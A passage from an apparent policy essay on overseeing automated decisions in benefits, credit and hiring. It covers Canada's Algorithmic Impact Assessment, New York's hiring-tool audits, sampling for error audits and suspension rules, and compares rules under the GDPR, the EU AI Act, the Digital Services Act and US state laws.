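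Reviewers who know they are in a trial may also pay more attention than they would in their ordinary work, so a good result doesn't guarantee good oversight later. A bad result is more informative, because reviewers who miss half the planted errors in a trial are unlikely to do better outside it.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has required a form of written justification, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, since April 2019, according to Kaye (2024) in *AI Governance on the Ground*. The department that wants the system answers the assessment's questions itself, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It must then publish the final result.

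The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores a system's risk with 65 questions worth up to 169 points, most of them for the data the system uses and its effects on people. Another 41 questions about safeguards are worth up to 75 points. A department that earns at least 60 of these (80%) may deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system on one of four levels, from little impact (I) to very high impact (IV).

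Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at level III. With 60 safeguard points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at level II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI, reports that a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Going from 59 safeguard points to 60 would therefore free the department from having a person make every final decision. Where the requirement does apply, the assessment of the whole system results in the case-by-case review that Green considers unreliable.

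The instructions also tell officials to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it makes the system look safer when the question is about risk.

Departments were slow to comply. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 the employment and transport agencies, the veterans department and the federal police had all assessed systems, according to Kaye. Amendments in 2023 required departments to publish the assessment before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so outsiders can now object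 before anyone gets a decision. But they have no veto, so Canada's procedure does not reach Green's second stage.

### Public registers

A register lists the automated systems a government uses, so that journalists, researchers and claimants' lawyers know what to ask about. Registers are still uncommon. Only 18% of countries require governments to disclose their algorithmic systems, the lowest result for any indicator in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Canada has a public register of federal AI uses, and Colombia introduced disclosure duties in 2025.

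A register that relies on agencies to report their own systems will leave some out. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that New York State had no inventory when the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited four of its agencies, and that staff were confused about whether their existing tools counted as AI. New York City publishes an annual list. The March 2026 list contained a record number of tools, but DiNapoli found it still incomplete and found that the city depended on what agencies chose to report, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city council had ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess the tools and take complaints from the public. In July, City Hall said that the office was moving ahead and had six positions in the budget, but by late August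 it had announced nothing more.

A tax or benefits authority could check its register of AI systems against its contracts and its letters to the public. This would find more systems than sending a questionnaire to managers who aren't sure what counts as AI.

### A trial run without consequences

A system can score well on a questionnaire, appear in a register and still be wrong half the time. Before launch, an agency can measure how often the system is wrong by running it alongside existing practice. Officials decide real cases as before, while the software decides the same cases without affecting anyone.

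Suppose staff and the software each decide the same 5,000 claims and disagree on 400. A panel of experienced officials reviews those 400 without knowing which decisions came from the software, and finds the staff right in 240 cases and the software right in 160. The software would have made 80 more errors than the staff. The panel should also check a sample of the 4,600 claims on which the staff and the software agreed, since both will make the same mistake if they use the same faulty income record.

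Robodebt's designers could easily have tested income averaging on old income mismatches that officers had already resolved using payroll records. Comparing the debts calculated by averaging with the officers' findings would have exposed the method's error for people who worked only part of the year.

A silent trial doesn't show how staff will behave once they see the software's recommendations. To find that out, an agency needs a randomised trial like the one in Dane County. It could run a silent trial first and then a randomised one, and begin with decisions it can easily reverse.

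### New York's hiring audits

An agency or employer that has launched a system has reasons not to look too hard for its own mistakes, so many proposals rely on outside auditors. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred private employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor divides each sex and racial group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups, and American regulators compare this ratio with four-fifths. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

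Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for these documents because the city kept no central collection. They found 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The other 98% did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences their choices enough for the law to apply. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one it doesn't cover, and the study *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this uncertainty. Some employers avoided such tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

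Many of the audits revealed little about how a tool worked in practice. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. About a sixth of the audit reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. Some of these tests used randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats applicants.

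Missing data caused a more common problem. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If they were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for Black applicants would be 90 out of 300, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6.

Of the audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of at least some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of worst-case calculation wherever they had the numbers and found that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander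 applicants from the results.

The city checked these documents poorly. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office. A law can therefore lead to many audits without anyone finding out whether the tools discriminate.

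### How many cases to check

An audit can measure errors directly if the auditor works out the right answer in a random sample of cases. For a benefits system, this would mean contacting claimants and employers as well as rereading the file. The sample can be surprisingly small. If a system makes 10 million decisions and the auditor finds 50 errors in a random 1,000, the estimated error rate is 5%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

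1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 percentage points either way. At ten hours a case, the audit would take 10,000 hours, the work of about six people for a year. A ten-minute look at all 10 million decisions would take more than 160 times as long.

But a sample large enough for the whole population can be far too small for a minority. A group that makes up 1% of claimants will contribute only about ten of the 1,000 cases. If the system gets 20% of that group's cases wrong, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten are correct and the auditor sees no problem. Usually she would see one, two or three errors from the group among some 50 in the whole sample, and she could easily overlook them. Across all 10 million decisions, the system would be making 20,000 errors in this group.

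Auditors deal with this by stratifying the sample, drawing a fixed number of cases from each group. If 400 of the 1,000 cases come from the small group, its 20% error rate has a margin of about 4 points. The other 600 cases still give everyone else's rate to within about 1.7 points. The auditor then has to weight the groups by their real size, since errors in the small group would otherwise inflate the overall rate.

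She can stratify only by groups she has thought of and can identify in the records. If nobody suspects that people with two part-time jobs are at risk, she won't draw extra cases from that group.

A small agency also has to check a larger share of its decisions, because precision depends far more on the size of the sample than on the size of the population. An agency that makes 5,000 decisions a year would have to check about 800 of them, nearly one in six, to achieve the same 1.4 points. Small agencies could share the cost of auditing a system that they all use, although the New York audits show what can go wrong when auditors pool data from users with different settings. They could also accept a less precise estimate where the decisions matter less.

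### Who chooses the auditor, and what she can see

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may choose lenient ones. One auditor in New York stated whether each tool "passed" its standards. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. This suggests leniency but doesn't prove it, since an employer whose tool did badly could have stopped using it and published nothing. A regulator could remove much of the suspicion by appointing the auditors and charging the companies for the audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive in a standard format. This would also prevent employers from replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, as some in New York did.

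Auditors also need access to the data. Auditors working under the New York law told researchers they had trouble getting it. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse access, because an auditor can inspect a model in confidence. The researchers who studied pymetrics could find the disparities hidden in its pooled results because the company had given them access to its records.

### Watching groups and reading appeals

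An agency's own analysts should be able to catch a sudden fault before the yearly audit by comparing each group's refusal rate from week to week. If they track 500 groups and investigate every rate outside the range that chance produces 95% of the time, they will get about 25 false alarms a week. Widening the range to three standard deviations reduces this to one or two. A group of 1,000 claimants that normally has 100 refusals would then set off an alarm at nearly 130, so the check would easily catch a fault that raised the number to 400.

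Monitoring of this kind detects changes, so it would have missed the error in Robodebt's formula, which was there from the first day. Refusal rates also don't show whether the refusals are correct, so auditors have to check cases to find out.

Appeals give an agency checked cases at no extra cost, and each involves a person who knows her own circumstances. But the people who appeal are not a random sample of those the system has wronged. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people with severe mental illness, of whom 2% appeal, and 200 self-employed people, of whom 40% appeal. If every appeal succeeds, the agency will see 20 errors among people with mental illness and 80 among the self-employed, so it will probably correct the smaller problem first.

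Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this places the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use the right. Even those who use it may wait a long time for a remedy.

New York City's hiring law shows that a low number of complaints can be misleading. The state comptroller's staff called the city's information line, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. In 75% of these test calls, the complaint never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received very few complaints and told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,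 published by a firm that sells audits of hiring tools. The department declined to research why it received so few complaints.

Appeals are useful for showing auditors where to look. If a claimant proves that the system counted her second job twice, an auditor can then draw 400 cases from people with second jobs, a group nobody had thought to sample. Whenever an appeal succeeds, the agency can also search its records for the same error and correct it for people who never appealed.

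### The power to stop

All this evidence reduces harm only if someone acts on it. A suspension rule sets out in advance what result will stop the system and who may restart it. For example, a benefits agency could commit to stopping automated refusals if an audit of 1,000 cases found more than 60 errors, and to resuming them only with an outside body's consent. Automated approvals could continue, so most people would still get paid on time.

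With a limit of 60, a system whose true error rate is 7% would fail the audit nearly nine times in ten. But a system with an acceptable rate of 5% would also fail about 7% of the time by chance, or almost once a year if the audits are monthly. The agency could audit a second sample before stopping the system, though this would prolong the harm if the first result was right. The agency also needs enough trained staff to take over the refusals, so one that dismissed its caseworkers when it bought the software may be unable to switch it off.

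If a system's approval has an expiry date, the system stops unless someone renews the approval. New York City's hiring law works this way on paper, since an employer may not use a tool whose last bias audit is more than a year old. Gerchick and colleagues could find follow-ups to only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, but the city did not routinely check whether audits were up to date, according to Timko and Schmidt.

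A rule that suspended income averaging after ten tribunal rulings against it would have forced someone to defend Robodebt openly years before the Federal Court case. But a department that ignored the tribunal might have ignored its own suspension rule too, so an outside body must be able to enforce it. New York's comptroller could investigate and make recommendations but could not enforce them. The city department accepted 10 of his 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to commit to looking for violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigating the ones his staff had already found.

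## What the law requires at present

An outside body needs legal powers to force an agency or company to change a system, and most laws on automated decisions apply only in particular circumstances. Some apply only when no person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act applies to listed uses such as hiring and lending, and its Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users. An organisation may be able to avoid a duty by changing the circumstances that trigger it.

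### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The CJEU reads it as a prohibition, so the person does not have to invoke it. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency usually relies on a law that authorises automation, so a claimant's protection depends largely on the safeguards in that law.

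Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

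The guidelines cover most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but they don't require evidence that reviewers catch errors. A company could satisfy the guidelines with well-trained staff who, like the radiologists in the mammography experiment, often follow wrong advice.

The SCHUFA judgment extended Article 22 to credit agencies when lenders rely heavily on their scores. In the later Austrian case, the CJEU suggested that a company could explain an automated assessment by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €300 more a month. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

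This right to an explanation is also tied to Article 22. The GDPR guarantees information about a system's logic "at least" for decisions the article covers, so a company that persuades a court that a person took a meaningful part in a decision may not have to explain the decision in as much detail.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the article as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law. The same package led to this year's changes to the AI Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment to the article, which is still pending, would allow a company to treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a lender with enough loan officers would find it hard to argue that automation is necessary.

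Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations fully automate most significant decisions without needing one of the EU's three exceptions. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

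The British act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and it lets a minister specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. Because automation is usually lawful anyway, a British lender has less reason than a German one to employ a token reviewer. It still has some reason, because a lender that can show meaningful involvement does not have to offer a review afterwards. The main difference for the applicant is that EU law restricts whether the lender may automate the decision at all, while British law mostly gives her a remedy after a refusal.

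### Uses on the AI Act's list

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when they are used for certain purposes, including sorting job applicants, assessing eligibility for benefits, scoring people's credit and pricing life or health insurance. Having a person nominally review the system's decisions doesn't usually change this classification. A provider can claim an exemption if its system performs only a minor or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision, but not if the system profiles people. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

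Four articles of the Act deal most directly with oversight.

- **Article 14** requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help her remain aware of automation bias.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, tell people that they are using it in decisions about them, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.
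- **Article 27** requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must describe whom it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It leaves out most private employers that use hiring software.
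- **Article 86** lets a person who suffers a significant adverse effect from certain decisions ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These duties combine case-by-case review with some institutional oversight. Article 27 requires something similar to the written justification that Green proposes, but a deployer only has to notify the regulator of the result and doesn't need approval. Most providers check their own compliance with the Act. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently fall under the part of the scheme that involves outside assessors, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

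### Why the AI Act's duties start late

Articles 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the main reasons were delays in the technical standards that show providers how to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs more than was justified.

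The legislators postponed Articles 14 and 26 together, but the lack of standards is a better reason to delay Article 14 than Article 26. A company designing a hiring tool needs to know which oversight features would count as adequate, but an agency doesn't need a technical standard to train its reviewers or let them change a decision.

Many systems will remain outside the rules even after December 2027. Suppose a lender starts using a new credit model in November 2027. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply to the model unless its design later changes significantly. The provider could keep selling it to other lenders without complying, because the exemption covers every system of the same type and model. Had the model first been adopted in January 2028, the rules would have applied from the start. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and change little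 afterwards. It may be hard to tell whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change.

Systems intended for public authorities must meet these requirements by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whatever their age. An older benefits system could therefore run for another three and a half years without meeting them.

Article 86 is outside the postponed chapters and has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers decisions based on a listed high-risk system, and the rule for classifying systems as high-risk has been postponed. A borrower who asked for an explanation today might face an argument over whether any system yet counts as high-risk. The exemption for older systems could also defeat her request. She has a safer claim under the GDPR if the decision was solely automated.

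Some relevant parts of the AI Act already apply, although the amendment weakened one of them. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will set a stricter standard for people who oversee high-risk systems.

The amendment also makes it easier to test systems for discrimination. Deployers of high-risk systems may now, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. This could help fill gaps like the one Gerchick and colleagues found in New York, where most hiring audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. But the regulation does not require deployers to run such tests, and it bars other parties from accessing the data, which may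 make it harder to bring in an outside auditor.

### Platforms with 45 million users

The Digital Services Act sets stricter duties for online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated. The first group designated, which included Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, had to comply from August 2023.

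Every year a designated platform must assess the serious risks that arise from its service, including threats to fundamental rights, elections and the well-being of minors. It must consider how its ranking systems contribute to these risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also offer users at least one way of ranking content that does not rely on profiling. Assessing the whole ranking system makes more sense than having a person check each ranking.

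An independent auditor must check the platform's compliance at least once a year. If the result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommended measures or explain why it has not. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do in New York. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the Act bars any auditor that has recently sold the platform other services related to the audit, and forbids fees that depend on the result.

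The Act requires human oversight of some individual decisions. When a user complains that a platform removed a post or closed an account, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't leave it entirely to software. This rule covers platforms with far fewer than 45 million users, though it exempts the smallest companies.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Its first fine under that Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading account verification, a poor advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not the ranking of posts. Under the AI Act, as amended in July, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI built into the largest platforms, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The two laws can therefore apply to the same system.

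These duties, including an annual independent audit, apply to online platforms with enough users, such as large video services. They do not cover a lender or benefits agency, however many people it decides about. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, but it is not covered because it is a credit agency and not an online platform.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, binds most federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The rules still apply when an official formally makes the decision but bases it mainly on the AI's output.

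A federal agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and they must stop using a system that does not meet the requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. Having to stop using a system is a stronger remedy than a fine, which taxpayers would pay. But a future administration can withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress, and it does not cover state agencies such as those that set care budgets in Arkansas and Idaho.

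California has two sets of rules that depend on how far an employer or other business leaves a decision to software. One set, the state privacy agency's regulations, applies from 1 January 2027 when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in decisions about credit, housing, education, jobs or health care. Businesses must then notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and in many cases let people opt out. These duties don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, but the regulations don't require that person to do the review well.

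The other law, SB 947, concerns workers who lose their jobs or face discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In October 2025 he had vetoed a broader bill that would have covered almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). He called that bill "overly broad" and pointed out that the privacy agency's rules would cover part of the problem, as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

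SB 947 forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system when it dismisses or disciplines an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the result. The employer may not use the output for the decision if it can't corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive written notice and can ask for a description of her data that the system used. If someone shows that an employer used such a system to decide, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

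The burden of proof should help workers, who can't see how much weight their manager gave to a score. But the law lets reviewers corroborate a score with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a woman because its records show long gaps between her scans. A reviewer could confirm the gaps from those records without learning that her scanner was broken. The successful reviewers in Allegheny County had information that their system lacked. The Californian law allows reviewers to use such information, for example by interviewing witnesses, but doesn't require them to.

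The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs an employer $100 and the authorities detect one violation in ten, the expected penalty for skipping the review is only $50. A lawsuit could cost more, since courts can award damages. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version of the bill let workers sue for damages themselves, but the legislature removed that provision. That leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

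Colorado replaced a broad AI law with a narrower one before the original took effect. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, and deployers to run a risk-management programme and assess their systems every year. The replacement, signed in May 2026, drops all three duties, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The new law mostly protects people individually. It keeps the case-by-case review that Green doubts and removes much of the institutional oversight he favours.

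In Colorado, from 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as one about a job, a loan or insurance. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The person can then correct factual errors in her data and ask for human review. Jones Walker adds that only a trained person with the power to change the outcome may carry out this review, and that she may not simply accept the system's output.

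A company can refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable", but it has to support the refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A large lender may find it difficult to produce that evidence. If it turned down 50,000 applicants and 5% of them asked for a half-hour review, the reviews would take 1,250 hours, less than a year's work for one employee.

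A token reviewer is less useful to a company under Colorado's test of material influence than under a test of sole automation. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review. If a language model's summary left out an applicant's explanation for a missed payment, it could affect the decision as much as a score would. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers think the act does not apply to state and local governments. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. A federal court order in a lawsuit involving the AI company xAI temporarily prevents him from doing so.

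### Australia

Australia has no general law on when government may automate a decision. Individual statutes let an agency head arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treat those decisions as the agency head's own. This makes the agency head formally responsible, but it doesn't require anyone to check the decisions.

Without such a provision, a person may be unable to hold the government to what its computer produced. In 2014 the tax office sent Antonios Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt for about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. In 2018 the Full Federal Court ruled against him by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process, and nobody at the tax office had decided to cancel the interest.

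The Robodebt Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. The framework is still a plan, and the Senate's aged-care override bill has not become law.

A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people, would allow computers to make evaluative judgements. One example of such a judgement is deciding whether a support is "reasonable and necessary", which is the scheme's existing test. Two people with the same diagnosis may need different help because one lives with a healthy partner and the other looks after a frail parent. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, an official advisory body, recommended that software should generally make decisions itself only when they involve no discretion.

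### China

China has had binding rules on automated decisions since November 2021. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and forbids unreasonable price differences between people. People can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and can refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means. The organisation must also assess the risks beforehand. Serious violations can lead to fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

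This resembles Article 22 of the GDPR and has the same weakness, since a company can claim that a person took part. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to individual services. Platforms must let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and companies that use algorithms to assign orders and pay to delivery workers must protect those workers' rights. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. Registration lets officials see the whole system, but they can use it for political control as well as for the benefit of the people the system affects.

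### Gaps between the rules

The table sets out the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duty | Start date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Do not automate without an exception; provide safeguards | May 2018 | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Inform people; offer human intervention and a challenge | February 2026 | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
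| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Listed use of AI | Design for oversight; appoint competent overseers | 2 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Listed use by certain deployers | Assess effects on rights before first use | 2 December 2027 | Set by each member state |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Adverse decision based on a listed system | Explain the decision | Formally 2 August 2026 | Set by each member state |
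| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users and designation | Assess and reduce risks; undergo a yearly audit | From August 2023 | Up to 6% of turnover |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI as a principal basis for a federal decision | Test, monitor, oversee and offer appeals | April 2026 | Agency must stop using the system |
| California privacy rules | Technology replaces human judgment in an important decision | Notify, explain and often allow an opt-out | 1 January 2027 | Fines per violation |
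| California SB 947 | Main reliance on software to dismiss or discipline | Have a person corroborate the output | 1 July 2027 | $500 per violation, plus possible damages |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Material influence on an important decision | Explain, correct data and offer human review | 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold | Action by the attorney general |
| China, Article 24 | Automated decision with significant effects | Explain; let people refuse sole automation | November 2021 | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |

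A hypothetical German bank shows how a population-scale system can avoid most of the EU's rules. Its credit model, in use since 2024, refuses 100,000 applicants a year. An employee spends ten seconds confirming each refusal, which takes about 280 hours a year. The bank then claims that its decisions are not solely automated. The AI Act will not cover the model even after December 2027 unless the bank changes the model's design, and the Digital Services Act doesn't apply because the bank is not an online platform.

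A court would probably reject the bank's claim about Article 22. The 2018 guidelines require more than a ten-second check, and under the SCHUFA judgment, how heavily the bank relies on the score also matters. But someone must first bring a case, and an applicant whose letter was approved by an employee has little reason to suspect that the employee barely looked. OQ waited about five years for her judgment. The regulator could investigate without a complaint, but it would need to know where to look.

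Robodebt shows how much the definitions matter. The EU's AI Act would probably not have covered it, because officials wrote the averaging formula themselves and the program only applied it. California's new employment law also excludes calculators. Colorado's definition is broad enough to include a formula, but its act does not apply to government agencies. Article 22 of the GDPR fits best because it applies regardless of the technique. Under such a rule, the Australian department would have needed a law authorising automated debts and providing suitable safeguards.

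None of these rules expressly requires a deployer to check a random sample of its decisions against the right answers. The AI Act comes close, because providers will have to state how accurate a high-risk system is and monitor it once it is in use. But a provider can measure accuracy against an agency's old records, mistakes included. A benefits agency could comply with all four articles on oversight and still not know how many eligible people it had refused.

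## Whether oversight can wait for superintelligence

The EU has postponed its main duties for hiring and credit systems until December 2027, and several American states have focused on the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Premise 6 is that waiting for more capable systems gains nothing. Some of its opponents would leave today's benefit and hiring software alone until AI becomes far more dangerous. Others would oversee that software eventually, but only after dealing with the most capable models.

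### Laws for the largest developers

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 apply according to a developer's size or the risk of a catastrophe, not the number of people a deployed system decides for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, uses similar criteria. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.

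Robodebt would have met none of these conditions. Its formula needed almost no computing power, a government department ran it, and the harm was spread across hundreds of thousands of separate letters. If the department had used an advanced model to write those letters, the model's developer would have had duties under such a law, but none would have concerned whether the debts were correct.

Computing power appeals to lawmakers as a trigger for oversight because they can measure it before anyone gets hurt. In *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI's risks to society, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell suggest that heavy use of computing power could be enough to trigger oversight. They cite Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted companies to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips.

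A test based on effects would miss a model still in the laboratory, which hasn't made decisions about anyone but could be stolen or could attack outside computers during a trial. A test based on computing power wouldn't cover the spreadsheet Idaho used to set care budgets. A government that adopts one test therefore still has a reason to adopt the other.

### What waiting would gain

Regulators employ few people who understand AI. If a highly capable system could cause permanent damage, preventing it might be a better use of their time than checking loan refusals, even if the damage is unlikely. An inspector with a one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster that would kill 100 million people would save 100 lives on average, which few audits of benefits decisions could match. But nobody can estimate such a chance with confidence, and if it were one in a billion, the inspector would save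 a tenth of a life on average.

The argument also assumes that the same people could do either job. Someone who can trace payslips usually can't test whether a model would help build a weapon, so moving benefits auditors to an AI laboratory would achieve little. Governments can move money and parliamentary time more easily, so the two jobs do compete for those.

Supporters of waiting can also argue that agencies can reverse most of today's errors. England's government replaced the exam grades within days, and Australia refunded the Robodebt payments. But no refund could reverse the deaths that two mothers described to the Robodebt inquiry. Even a purely financial error lasts until someone with the power to correct it finds it, so this argument relies on the audits and appeals that waiting would postpone.

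Existing law may be enough for ordinary software. Discrimination law was enough in the Finnish credit case, and income averaging was already illegal under social security law. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view of AI in general in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt inventions much more slowly than researchers produce them. They reject sudden superintelligence as a basis for policy and want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They also predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems.

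Their view weakens the case for waiting, because it implies that there is no superintelligence to wait for. It does support letting employment regulators deal with hiring software instead of creating a new AI authority. But existing law often works slowly, as it did with Robodebt.

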